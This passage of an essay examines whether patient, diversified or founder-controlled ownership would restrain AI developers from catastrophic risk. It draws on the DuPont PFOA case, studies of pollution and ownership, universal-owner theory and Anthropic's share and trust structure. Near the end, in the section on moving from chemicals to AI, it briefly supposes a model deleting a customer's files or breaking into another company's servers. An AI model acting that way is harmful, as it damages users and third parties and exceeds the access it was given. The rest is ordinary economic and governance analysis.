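Caring about one's own life can also be a reason to build advanced AI quickly. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarizes a thought experiment from his earlier work in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year if all goes well, but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Someone who gains the same satisfaction from each doubling of income would accept up to a 33% chance of extinction. For people who gain less from each successive doubling, the limit is 2% or lower. Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may be closer to the first type.

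The acceptable risk rises again if AI also cures diseases. Even the more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25% if success halved the death rate, because a selfish person cares only about her total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI. Jones notes that this holds even if society stops discounting the future. Longer horizons could strengthen the motive to take the risk, since an owner who thinks decades ahead has more reason to value a cure for the diseases of old age.

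A death from cancer differs from an extinction mainly in that the patient's children and grandchildren can go on living, and later generations can still be born. People who do not yet exist own no shares and cannot sue, and Jones's selfish population gives their lives no weight.

The modest altruism in his simulations adds only one future population the size of today's, with each future life worth twice the remaining life of an average American. That more than doubles average spending, from 8.1% of output to 18.4%.

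A long investment horizon can easily be mistaken for concern for future generations. An investor who plans to hold shares for 100 years may often think about people not yet born, but as future customers. If they never exist, she loses the profit from selling to them. Their lives matter to her beyond that profit only if she has another reason to care, such as love for her descendants.

### Caring about the deaths and believing in them

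Barnett's comment and the replies to it involve two separate disagreements, over whether owners care if other people die and whether they believe AI could kill everyone. An owner might care deeply about other people but consider the danger a fantasy. Another might take the danger seriously but decide her own chance of a fortune is worth the risk.

Disbelief in the risk of catastrophe explains the behavior of ordinary investors better than that of AI company leaders. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put this risk at about 10% to 25% in interviews while continuing to develop AI. They may think that their rivals would be more reckless, or that the benefits to humanity justify the risk, so continuing doesn't prove that they are indifferent to other people's deaths. Their estimates may also be casual remarks rather than considered beliefs.

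The two disagreements call for different remedies. Barnett points out that a tax or similar regulation makes sense if companies are harming others. A tax would not help developers identify dangerous systems, so if the problem is that nobody knows what AI will do, governments should put more effort into finding out. Better information would still not make a selfish founder care about other people.

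A more patient owner has more reason to fear her own death. If she thinks extinction could come in ten years, she counts 39% of her loss when she discounts at 10% a year and 74% when she discounts at 3%. But she still counts only her own loss, and a lower discount rate makes no difference if she thinks the danger is imaginary.

Patience also gives her no financial reason to find out whether she is wrong. A patient investor may study a company's exposure to lawsuits for months, because it affects which shares she should buy. But nothing she learned about the risk of extinction would change her choice between Anthropic's shares and its bonds.

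## Whether patient owners have harmed outsiders less

Companies with many kinds of owner have polluted for centuries, so the argument can be tested on pollution, a harm that has already happened. If companies hurt outsiders mainly because they are impatient, those whose owners plan to stay for decades should pollute much less than the rest. If they do it mainly because owners ignore other people's losses, companies with patient owners should still pollute whenever it is profitable.

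Both sides expect a patient owner to avoid pollution that eventually costs her company more than it saved. They disagree about pollution that is profitable even in the long run. To test which side is right, researchers need either a case of such profitable pollution or a comparison of many companies whose owners differ in little besides patience.

### DuPont and C8

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct a decision by DuPont, an American chemical company founded in 1802. DuPont used a compound called PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. By 2003 its Washington Works plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River.

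DuPont's owners looked unusually patient. Five members of the du Pont family sat on its board in 1984, and three of them stayed until 2005 or 2006. The drinks company Seagram held a large stake, and its chairman and deputy chairman were also DuPont directors. A former chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court later praised DuPont's record of long-term investment.

DuPont's chief toxicologist found by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and in 1979 the company's laboratory reported that PFOA killed dogs. DuPont also knew by then that PFOA does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but told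 neither the authorities nor its neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area, and the samples contained PFOA.

That May, the heads of nine business units met to discuss whether DuPont should stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the emissions, or change nothing. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives changed nothing, and DuPont later more than doubled its production of PFOA.

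Stopping would have put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. The incinerator was far cheaper. It would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total that Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984 money. They put the harm to human health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived closest to the plant and leaving out all environmental damage. If the incinerator had prevented all of that harm, its benefit to society would have been almost twenty times its cost.

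DuPont's legal bill came decades later. In 2005 it settled a class action over drinking water for about $107 million, plus a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million. It also paid the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5 million for failing to report what it knew. In 2017 it settled about 3,500 personal lawsuits for $670 million. These payments total more than $1.1 billion, but Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8% a year, the rate on Treasury bills in 1984. That makes them worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision.

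The incinerator would therefore have saved DuPont money only if the chance of having to pay was above 19% ($18.8 million divided by $100 million). Shapira and Zingales doubt that executives thought it was that high. In 1991 the EPA briefly let chemical companies report old risks without full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, which suggests that companies had been withholding a lot of information.

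The case against DuPont also depended on luck:

- A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the first lawsuit because of a family connection.
- DuPont's in-house lawyer had written frank emails without realizing that the company's servers kept them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
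- The lawyers for the class spent $70 million of the settlement on a study of PFOA's health effects instead of sharing it out.

If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time. Shapira and Zingales offer that figure as an illustration, and it probably understates DuPont's risk of detection, because another lawyer or whistleblower might have exposed the company by a different route.

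### How much patience would have changed

Shapira and Zingales argue that the threat of lawsuits failed mainly because the payments came so late. If they had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself at any chance of detection above 7.4%. Greater patience would also raise the 1984 value of the payments and lower the chance of detection needed to justify the incinerator.

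The table below repeats their calculation at other discount rates. It assumes all the class action costs were paid in 2005, which gives a total close to their $100 million. It includes the incinerator's running costs only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, whereas their figure of $18.8 million corresponds to running it forever. Running costs rise with expected inflation of 4.2% a year.

| Yearly discount rate | Cost of the incinerator | Penalties if caught | Chance of detection at which the incinerator pays |
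|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5%, the ten-year government rate | $11 million | $43 million | 25% |
| 9.8%, the Treasury bill rate | $15 million | $97 million | 16% |
| 7.2%, or 3% after inflation | $20 million | $178 million | 11% |
| 4.2%, inflation only | $30 million | $372 million | 8% |

If the owners had put the chance of detection at 15%, a lower discount rate could have persuaded them to build the incinerator. But an owner who thought the chance was below 8% would not have built it even if she discounted only for inflation, and so cared as much about 2017 as about 1984. Using a higher rate also didn't make an owner short-sighted, because the US government was paying 13.5% to borrow for ten years in May 1984, so any investor who set aside a small sum could expect it to grow into a large one by the time a penalty arrived.

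Shapira and Zingales count penalties only up to 2017, but more claims may follow. The EPA has since designated PFOA a hazardous substance, which allows lawsuits over its cleanup. The discount rate matters most for payments made furthest in the future. An extra $2 billion paid in 2025 would have added only $43 million to the penalties for owners who discounted at 9.8%, but $370 million for an owner who discounted only for inflation, lowering that owner's threshold from 8% to about 4%.

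The discount rate still explains only part of the gap between DuPont's interests and society's. At a discount rate of 9.8%, owners who were certain to pay would have counted about 27% of the harm ($100 million out of $369 million). With a 10% chance of paying, they would have counted less than 3%. When the bill is expressed in 1984 money, the low chance of detection therefore did more than the long delay to keep them from counting the harm.

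DuPont's own conduct partly determined that chance. An in-house lawyer taught employees how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. When company scientists asked for money in 1991 to study its effects, executives decided to wait until someone sued. Shapira and Zingales warn that larger penalties can encourage this kind of secrecy, and a longer horizon should do the same, because it gives a distant penalty more weight. Cutting the chance of detection by ten percentage points was worth about $10 million to owners who discounted at 9.8% and $37 million to owners who discounted only for inflation. A patient owner who thinks she can hide the evidence may therefore spend more on hiding it instead of buying an incinerator.

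Someone who blames short-termism can still dispute this reading of the case. The executives who met in 1984 were not the family shareholders, and no document shows the board taking part in the decision. Most directors could receive awards that depended on the company's earnings. By 2003, when serious press coverage of PFOA began, 19 of the 29 directors had died or retired. The executives may have skipped the incinerator because they expected to be gone before any trouble started. The calculation can't show why they skipped it, but it suggests that a patient shareholder who cared only about money would have had little reason to overrule them.

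DuPont's executives may also have underestimated the harm. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although it left out important findings. If the executives believed this, they needed better information as well as better incentives.

One case also cannot show how common such decisions are. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because a rich company with a good reputation seemed unlikely to behave this way. Companies that built their incinerators did not end up in a famous lawsuit, so they are less likely to be studied. But long-term owners have presided over serious harm in at least one other case. *Production and Externalities* (2026) cites aggressive opioid marketing as an example of social costs far exceeding drug companies' legal liability. Purdue Pharma, one of the best-known opioid makers, belonged to a single family and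 had no impatient stock market investors to satisfy.

### Public and private companies

Studies of many companies can show whether DuPont was typical, but companies do not get their owners at random. Patient investors may prefer companies that were already clean, and a company that expects to pollute heavily may choose its form of ownership accordingly. Patience and pollution could therefore be correlated even if patience had no effect on pollution.

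Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, compared greenhouse gas emissions from American companies between 2007 and 2016, controlling for industry, year, location and many company characteristics. Independent private companies were less likely to pollute, and to incur EPA penalties, than publicly traded companies. Private companies backed by financial sponsors, such as private equity firms, were no different from publicly traded ones.

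A critic of short-termism would expect this pattern. A family that owns a factory may plan to leave it to its children, while a private equity firm usually plans to sell within several years. Energy-saving equipment pays for itself slowly, so owners who plan to keep a company longer have more reason to install it, which lowers emissions. They also have more reason to avoid penalties that might arrive after a shorter-term investor had sold.

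Independent owners differ from other owners in more than patience, though. They often live near their plants, have most of their wealth in one company, and share its name. Shive and Forster control for company size but can't control for an owner's conscience, and no outside event forced similar companies into different kinds of ownership. In an interview for Roddel's *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*, Shive called the question "very tough" to answer for a general sample of companies.

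Shive and Forster also found that public companies with more mutual fund ownership and larger boards had lower emissions, which they think may reflect closer oversight. This result fits the short-termism explanation less well, because mutual funds are not usually considered patient. Lu, Zhang and Ma, in *Heterogeneous Institutional Investor Response to Firm Environmental Regulatory Risk*, class them with short-horizon investors.

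The theoretical paper *Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues that how much pollution control an owner wants depends on the size of her stake. Suppose a filter costs a company $100 million and makes the air cleaner for everyone. Someone who owns half of the company pays $50 million for the cleaner air, while someone who owns a millionth pays $100 for the same air. The small shareholder therefore wants more filters, however long either of them plans to keep their shares. In the model, a shareholder whose stake is one divided by the size of the population wants the amount of pollution control that is best for society.

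That theory fits DuPont, where Shapira and Zingales think a large shareholder would have had too much money at stake to vote for less pollution. It does not obviously fit Shive and Forster's main result, because independent private companies usually have a few large owners but were still cleaner. This may be because large owners who live near a plant care more about the local air, or because patience outweighs the effect of a large stake, but the comparison alone cannot show which.

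### Long-term investors

*Institutional investors and corporate environmental costs* (2024) comes closer to a direct test of holding periods. It uses international data on the environmental damage companies do, measured in money. Companies did less damage when institutions such as pension funds and asset managers owned more of their shares. Long-term foreign investors, especially those from advanced economies, accounted for this. The finding counts in favour of patience.

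The result doesn't explain why those investors owned shares in cleaner companies. A foreign pension fund that plans to hold shares for fifteen years might press a company to clean up, or it might avoid dirty companies. It also matters that the investors were foreign, because if patience alone were enough, long-term domestic investors should have had much the same effect. Investors from rich countries may bring stricter environmental expectations, whatever their horizon.

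*Institutional Investors and Corporate Environmental, Social, and Governance Policies* measures toxic releases directly, but it sorts investors by location rather than by how long they hold shares. Its working-paper version covered 3,907 institutional investors from 1994 to 2010. Factories released fewer toxic chemicals when nearby institutions owned more of the company, and the link was stronger for local public pension funds and local funds that invest with social goals. It suggests that clients want these funds to do some good near home on their behalf. Local investors are also closer to the harm from the pollution.

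The best evidence for patience would come from an event that lengthened horizons without changing anything else. Shackleton, Yao and Zuo (2022), in *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon*, found that companies had better records on social responsibility when their insiders (directors and managers) had longer horizons. They used two legal changes to test whether the horizon was the cause. Antitakeover laws made it harder for a hostile buyer to replace a company's managers. The Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine let courts stop an employee from joining a rival if she would inevitably reveal trade secrets there. Both gave insiders reason to expect a longer stay, and neither depended on how responsible a particular company already was.

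This design deals with selection better than a simple comparison of owners. Shackleton and colleagues also found stronger effects at companies with more long-term institutional investors and at those that paid insiders under long-term contracts, as supporters of slow vesting would hope. But the legal changes also reduced the threat of takeover, which can free managers to spend shareholders' money on causes they like, even if they are no more patient than before. Shackleton and colleagues think good governance is the likelier explanation. Their outcome is also a broad measure of social responsibility, so a company can score well by treating its staff generously while continuing to pollute.

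Shareholders can also cut pollution by demanding it. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2019) used data on individual plants to study companies that environmental activist investors had targeted. These companies reduced toxic releases, cancer-causing pollution and greenhouse gases, and the air improved within a mile of their plants. The reductions came from new spending on equipment, and the study rules out lower production, biased reporting and some forms of selection as explanations. It describes such campaigns as an effective tool for long-term shareholders. However, the companies were responding to specific requests from the activists, so the study doesn't show that patience alone reduces pollution.

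### Why patient investors care

If long-term investors make companies behave better, their reasons for doing so matter for AI. *Why do institutions like corporate social responsibility investments?* (2019) finds that long-horizon investors drive spending on social responsibility because that spending insures a company's reputation. An investor who plans to stay for ten years is more likely to live through a scandal, so she values the insurance more. The spending also benefits outsiders, but the investor supports it to protect herself from loss.

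Investors can punish a polluter after the facts come out. Smith School of Business' *Patient capital is abandoning polluters* describes a study of bonds held by 17,000 mutual funds, pension funds and insurers. In the year after a major toxic release, investors sold between 7% and 40% of their holdings of the polluter's bonds, depending on the type of investor. Sales on that scale could raise the company's borrowing costs. DuPont escaped such pressure for decades because its investors didn't know about the PFOA in the water.

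Lu and colleagues found that banks, insurers and pension funds, which they treat as long-horizon investors, tended to buy more shares in companies facing greater environmental regulatory risk, while short-horizon investors sold. These trades roughly offset each other, which weakened the effect on share prices. An investor who can wait out a regulatory dispute may see a low share price as a bargain. The finding counts against the idea that patient investors reliably avoid dirty companies, but it does not prove that they favour them, because regulatory risk is not the same thing as pollution.

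The academic evidence linking investors' horizons to social responsibility has been mixed, according to *Institutional ownership horizon, corporate social responsibility and shareholder value*. The evidence on who pays for harm is clearer. In the studies of Texas oil wells and of parent companies' liability, companies behaved differently once the law changed how much of the damage they could avoid paying for.

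### From chemicals to AI

Patience had a better chance of preventing most of the pollution in these studies than it would have of preventing an AI catastrophe. PFOA harmed people around one plant year after year, so scientists could eventually compare them with people elsewhere and trace the cause. DuPont could also pay what the courts and regulators demanded, so a longer horizon gave more weight to a penalty it could bear. If an AI system started a pandemic, the developer could pay for only a small part of the harm, and after an extinction it would pay nothing. Patience would therefore probably do no more to prevent these harms than it does to prevent pollution.

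Greenhouse gases fit this description less well than PFOA does. Their damage is global, and companies can rarely be made to pay for it, yet Shive and Forster still found lower emissions at independent private companies. If better evidence showed that patience itself caused the difference, and that energy savings and fear of future regulation could not explain it, that would suggest patient owners respond to harm they never expect to pay for. The upper bound would then look much less secure.

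Conscience could produce that result, because long-term owners may come to identify with a company and feel ashamed of what it does, and no law limits how much shame they can feel. Such an owner might tolerate a little pollution but refuse any risk of killing millions of people. Evidence from chemical plants would then understate how much patient ownership could reduce harm from AI. Researchers could test this by finding companies whose owners became more patient for an unrelated reason, and whose pollution was legal, hard to trace to them and expensive to prevent. A large fall in pollution at those companies would be hard to explain by financial motives alone.

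A catastrophe might also be much harder to hide than a chemical in tap water. Shapira and Zingales expect reputation to deter companies best when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. Facing a 19% chance of having to pay, DuPont's owners would have counted about 5% of the harm to health. In the earlier hypothetical of a $5 trillion AI company, patient owners who were certain to lose everything counted 33% of the harm. If disasters reliably destroyed the companies that caused them, patience could do more for AI safety than it did for the people of West Virginia. But investigators would have to identify the company responsible, which might be hard if a terrorist had used several companies' models or if only the developer had useful records.

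The pollution studies apply most directly to the smaller failures that AI companies already have. A model that deletes a customer's files or breaks into another company's servers does limited damage, and the developer can pay for it. Such failures happen often enough for patient owners to expect to pay for some of them. If the precautions that prevent them also prevent catastrophes, longer horizons could reduce the larger risk indirectly, even though owners did not factor most of it into their decisions. If catastrophes have different causes, a company could become very good at avoiding the failures it pays for without becoming any less likely to cause a catastrophe.

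## Owners who hold a share of the whole economy

If an AI system causes a disaster that grounds flights for months, a pension fund that owns shares in both the developer and the airlines loses money on its airline shares, a loss that an investor who owns only the developer avoids. The fund probably also owns shares in the banks that lent to the airlines and the insurers that pay for cancelled trips, so it bears much of the damage one company does to others. Such a fund is called a universal owner, and it has a financial reason to restrain a dangerous developer even if no court ever makes the developer pay. Limited liability caps the fund's loss on its shares in the developer, but the fund also bears the losses on its other holdings.

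### From pension funds to index funds

The term "universal owner" dates from the 1990s, when it referred to pension funds. Hawley and Williams reported in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (1997) that institutions investing other people's money had come to own over half the shares of the 1,000 largest American companies. They argued in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* that these institutions were so widely diversified that they had a stake in a broad cross-section of the economy. Hawley adds in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics* (2011) that these institutions' long-term interests largely coincide with those of the economy as a whole.

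Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, turns this into a test for particular decisions. A diversified investor should want to stop a harm at its source if its share of the cost is smaller than the benefit to its whole portfolio. If BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, forced Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their share prices fell by 20%, its holdings would lose $6.3 billion. Condon uses a standard model of the climate and the economy to estimate that the cut would spare the portfolio $9.7 billion of damage over a century, discounted at 7% a year. BlackRock would gain a net $3.4 billion, while an investor who owned only Exxon would lose money.

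*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2022) bases its argument on risk rather than average returns. Diversification protects a fund against the failure of one company, because the fund's other holdings may do well. It does not protect against an event that hits nearly all companies at once, which Gordon calls a systematic risk. Investors dislike risk, so a fund can serve them by giving up some expected profit at one company to make such an event less likely.

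Gordon's clearest example is a bank so large that its failure would spread losses across the economy. If an activist investor pressed the bank to take more risk, an index fund (a fund that copies a whole market instead of picking shares) might do better to support cautious managers, even if the added risk would raise the bank's expected profit. Climate change is a weaker example because no single company can cause it, and Gordon notes that other producers might pump the oil that Exxon left in the ground. A leading AI developer could resemble either case. One model might start a catastrophe, much as the failure of Lehman Brothers spread the 2008 crisis, but a rival might release a similar model if the first developer held back.

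### What a universal owner would oppose

Suppose a developer is considering a release that would add $200 billion to its own value and cost other listed companies $300 billion in expectation. These invented figures divide its owners:

| Owner | Gain on the developer | Loss on other companies | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with 5% of the developer and 5% of everything else | $10 billion | $15 billion | loses $5 billion |
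| Fund with 10% of the developer and 5% of everything else | $20 billion | $15 billion | gains $5 billion |
| Founder with 2% of the developer and nothing else | $4 billion | nothing | gains $4 billion |

The first fund should oppose the release, and the other two owners should favour it. A fund that owns 5% of the other companies should favour the release once it owns more than 7.5% of the developer. A diversified fund that has bet heavily on AI may therefore still profit from a release that harms the rest of its portfolio. *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* points out that writers on universal owners have largely ignored this kind of conflict between those owners and a company's other shareholders.

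Universal ownership also weakens the motive to race. A fund that owns equal shares of three competing developers gains nothing when one takes customers from another. In Gan's model, this competition for customers was the main reason to refuse a delay, and patience did not weaken it. An owner of all three companies would ignore that competition and count the danger each company creates for the others, so the owner would accept a delay on the same terms as companies that decided jointly.

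Owning a share of every company also greatly reduces the risk of extinction that an owner would accept. In the earlier example, a release would add $300 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company. An owner who held no other shares and considered only money would accept a 16.7% risk of losing everything. Suppose that all listed companies together are worth $100 trillion and that the disaster would wipe them all out, as extinction would. A fund that held the same percentage of every company would accept a risk of only 0.3%. That is still more than thirty times the 0.009% risk that the American population would accept if it counted its own lives.

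### Losses that never reach the portfolio

The gap between 0.3% and 0.009% exists because a share portfolio does not include people's lives. If the release in the table cost other listed companies only $100 billion, but cost people who own no shares $2 trillion, the first fund would gain $5 billion and should support the release.

A pandemic would do much of its harm in this way. About half of the estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19 to the United States was lost output. Listed companies produced slightly more than 25% of American output in 2019, according to research cited in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023). If they had borne the same share of the lost output, they would have lost about $2 trillion, or an eighth of the total harm. Shareholders would have lost less, because some of a company's output pays its workers.

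The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about a third in early 2020 but returned to a record high in August, by which time COVID-19 had killed more than 150,000 Americans. Government aid and low interest rates helped prices recover, so the index understates the economic damage. But a fund that held its shares throughout recovered its losses within six months.

Tallarita, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, finds the same gap in climate change. Large companies can protect themselves in ways that help no one else, such as by moving an office away from a coast that floods. A fund would support that move even though the neighbours would still be flooded. In the AI case, a universal owner might be satisfied if the big banks and utilities it owned bought better defences against cyberattacks, even if small firms and households remained exposed.

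India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people, but Tallarita calculates that they supply only 8% of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. A disaster that mostly killed people in those regions might barely affect the funds.

Gordon accepts much of this. He says the people whose savings are in a fund have interests beyond their portfolios, and that a fund may ignore costs to people who own few shares or none. A nurse with a pension would presumably want her fund to count her own life, but its managers usually have a duty to look after her money.

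### Gains across the economy

A universal owner also shares in the profits that other companies make by using AI. Suppose the original release, which cost other listed companies $300 billion in expectation, would also raise their profits by $150 billion. The fund with 5% of everything would then gain $2.5 billion and should support the release. If the benefits to customers are real, counting them brings the fund's interests closer to society's. The founder in the table had no financial reason to count them except through the price customers would pay.

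But higher profits can come at other people's expense. If $100 billion of the $150 billion came from replacing workers who found no other paid work, society would gain only $50 billion from the higher profits. The release would then leave society $50 billion worse off overall, but the fund would still profit. Tallarita makes a similar point about mergers that raise prices, where the companies' owners can gain even if their customers lose more.

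Diversification can also make an owner more willing to accept risks that would ruin only the developer. A founder with nearly all her wealth in one company has reason to fear its collapse, but a fund with 2% of its money there can easily survive it. Gordon notes that diversified shareholders already push managers to take greater business risks for this reason. They should become cautious only where the company's failure would hurt their other holdings.

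### Whether funds behave this way

By 2019, the Climate Action 100+ campaign had pledges from 360 institutional investors to press companies for lower emissions. Condon observes that diversified investors supported climate proposals more than shareholders with concentrated holdings did, as her theory predicts. Gordon cites research suggesting that pressure from the largest asset managers did reduce emissions. Diversification could also explain why Shive and Forster found lower emissions at public companies with more mutual fund ownership.

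None of this shows that funds knowingly sacrificed one company to protect the rest. Tallarita points out that an investor may want an oil company to cut emissions because she expects new regulation to make them expensive. She would be protecting her investment in that company, and would want the same cuts if she owned nothing else.

Investors seem to be doing much less about AI. Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, complained in Institutional Investor in the summer of 2026 that few funds asked about the safety of the most advanced systems. He suggested asking who outside a company can verify its controls, and whether anyone at the company has ever used their authority to halt a deployment. Unlike shareholders in listed companies, investors in private AI laboratories generally cannot vote, and they may learn only what their fund manager chooses to tell them.

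### Votes and conflicting duties

Even a fund that wanted to stop a release might be unable to if the company's founders can outvote everyone else, as Anthropic's can. Tallarita found the same obstacle in fossil fuels. Companies in which an insider owned more than a fifth of the shares made up 61% of the total value of 253 listed oil, gas and coal companies. Such insiders often have much of their wealth in the one company, so they have little reason to sacrifice it for other people's portfolios.

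Fund managers also face conflicts between their own funds. American law requires each mutual fund to serve its own investors, so a manager may not sacrifice one fund to help another. Tallarita simulated a cut in emissions that would cost oil companies $1 trillion and bring other companies $1.2 trillion. State Street's $411.5 billion S&P 500 fund would gain $2.6 billion, but its $25.3 billion energy fund would lose $4.2 billion. A manager that ran a broad index fund and a technology fund would face the same problem if it tried to restrain an AI developer. Kahan and Rock (2023) add that sacrificing one company for the portfolio could expose investors to lawsuits, and they expect that universal owners will not act together.

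The manager would also gain little. Blocking the original release would save the fund $5 billion, which, at an annual fee of 0.1% of assets, is worth $5 million a year to the manager. Rival managers with the same shares would benefit without doing the work. Tallarita leaves this problem out and assumes that managers serve their clients. Including it would make his conclusions even more pessimistic.

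Gordon thinks the obstacles are manageable. A fund doesn't need its own team of AI experts if it can vote on proposals that other shareholders have written. A shareholder without control may vote however it likes, and funds already apply voting guidelines across their whole portfolios, even where a guideline may be wrong for a particular company. On the risk of lawsuits, Gordon (2023) replies that Kahan and Rock rely on an obscure Delaware case from 1923 that a later decision substantially narrowed. The dispute is partly about how much influence makes an investor a controller who owes duties to the other shareholders.

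CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) discusses a ruling in which a Delaware court refused to make directors run a company for the benefit of diversified investors' portfolios. Directors may still consider those investors' wishes, and the court described ways for a company to make this a binding duty. Enriques and Romano would go further and adapt company law. Most companies would still maximize their own value, but the law would give more weight to diversified shareholders at "central" companies, whose failures could spread across the economy. A leading AI developer might well count as central.

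Funds can also press for rules that bind every company. Andrus and Simpson describe how CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, has used seats on regulators' advisory boards to argue for mandatory reporting of climate risks. A safety rule for all AI developers would suit a universal owner better than restraint by a single developer, because rivals could not go ahead with what that developer held back from, and its founders could not vote the rule down.

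Tallarita fears that faith in index funds will reduce public support for regulation, and Roe has the same fear about faith in longer horizons. In response to an early draft, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote that if politicians refuse to fight climate change, BlackRock will probably do something anyway. Tallarita accepts that diversified investors have more reason to act than undiversified ones, but he expects them to do very little.

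### Diversification and patience together

A universal owner can still put little value on harm that is decades away. Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could help prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. If the fund discounted at 7%, a typical rate for the stock market, it would pay no more than $55 million in 2023. At 2% to 3%, it would pay between $1 billion and $2 billion. An investor who owned only the polluting companies, and expected none of the damage to fall on them, would pay nothing at any of these rates.

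Diversification therefore leads an owner to count other companies' losses, which patience alone does not do. Patience then gives those losses more weight when they are far off. A patient universal owner has a financial reason to worry about an AI disaster that would close factories in 2050, but not about the people it would kill, unless their deaths lowered the value of something in the portfolio.

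## Founder control, trusts and public-benefit charters

Someone who controls a company can refuse to endanger other people because she cares about them, even if she would lose nothing by their deaths. Supporters of founder control, mission trusts and public-benefit charters rely on this. In their view, the mistake in the argument about horizons is to treat protected control as just another way to make owners patient.

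### Patience and concern for outsiders

Protection from impatient shareholders lets a company's leaders wait longer for profits or give them up permanently. Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This warning covers more than patience, because a company that was only patient would not knowingly sacrifice its investors' long-term interests.

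The earlier example of a catastrophe 20 years away can show how much difference this makes. The catastrophe would do $15 trillion of harm, the company is worth $1.5 trillion, and every $7 billion of safety spending halves a 10% risk. Suppose that the person in control counts a tenth of other people's losses as well as the owners' own:

| Who decides | Loss counted, in today's money | Risk that remains |
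|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 10%, counts only owners' losses | $111 billion | 9.1% |
| Discounts at 10%, counts a tenth of other people's | $323 billion | 3.1% |
| Discounts at 3%, counts only owners' losses | $415 billion | 2.4% |
| Discounts at 3%, counts a tenth of other people's | $1.2 trillion | 0.8% |

Concern for outsiders cuts the remaining risk by about two thirds at either discount rate. In the same example, a year's delay costs $100 billion and removes the whole 10% risk, so it is worth a tenth of the loss the decision-maker counts. The delay is worth $42 billion to someone with patience alone, $32 billion to someone with concern alone, and $120 billion to someone with both, so only the last would agree to it.

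However, protected control helps controllers pursue the aims they already have and does not itself create this concern. In August 2026 Meta, which its founder Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times notes that Meta had for years resisted shareholder activists who raised such issues at its annual meetings. Those investors wanted Meta to do less harm to outsiders, but Zuckerberg's votes protected the company from their pressure.

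Founders with extra votes do not usually seem to sacrifice profit. Since 1980, American technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes these figures from Jay Ritter's data. The gap may exist because stronger companies find it easier to demand such terms, but the figures still fit founders who pursue profit patiently better than founders who regularly give it up.

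### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders own Class A shares, which have one vote each but together carry 49.9% of the votes on most matters, however many shares exist. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to a company formed by the seven co-founders, each of whom has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

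The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees at the time of the October filing were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. thezvi thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

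Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to choose directors willing to do it.

| Group | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, acting together | Decide most shareholder votes and elect three directors | Remove the trust's directors on their own |
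| Trust | Elect and remove four directors | Run the company or dismiss its chief executive |
| Board | Dismiss the chief executive or halt a release | Outvote the founders on shareholder matters |
| Public shareholders | Sell their shares, or settle a vote on which the founders are deadlocked | Outvote the founders |

The founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them, according to thezvi. Employees have Class E shares for a few protected matters, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust, Fortune (2026) reports. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation that October and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

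The trust also has to fill its seats to hold a majority on the board. In early October it had three directors and one vacancy, so the board was split evenly between its three directors and three others. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the vacancy gave him the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

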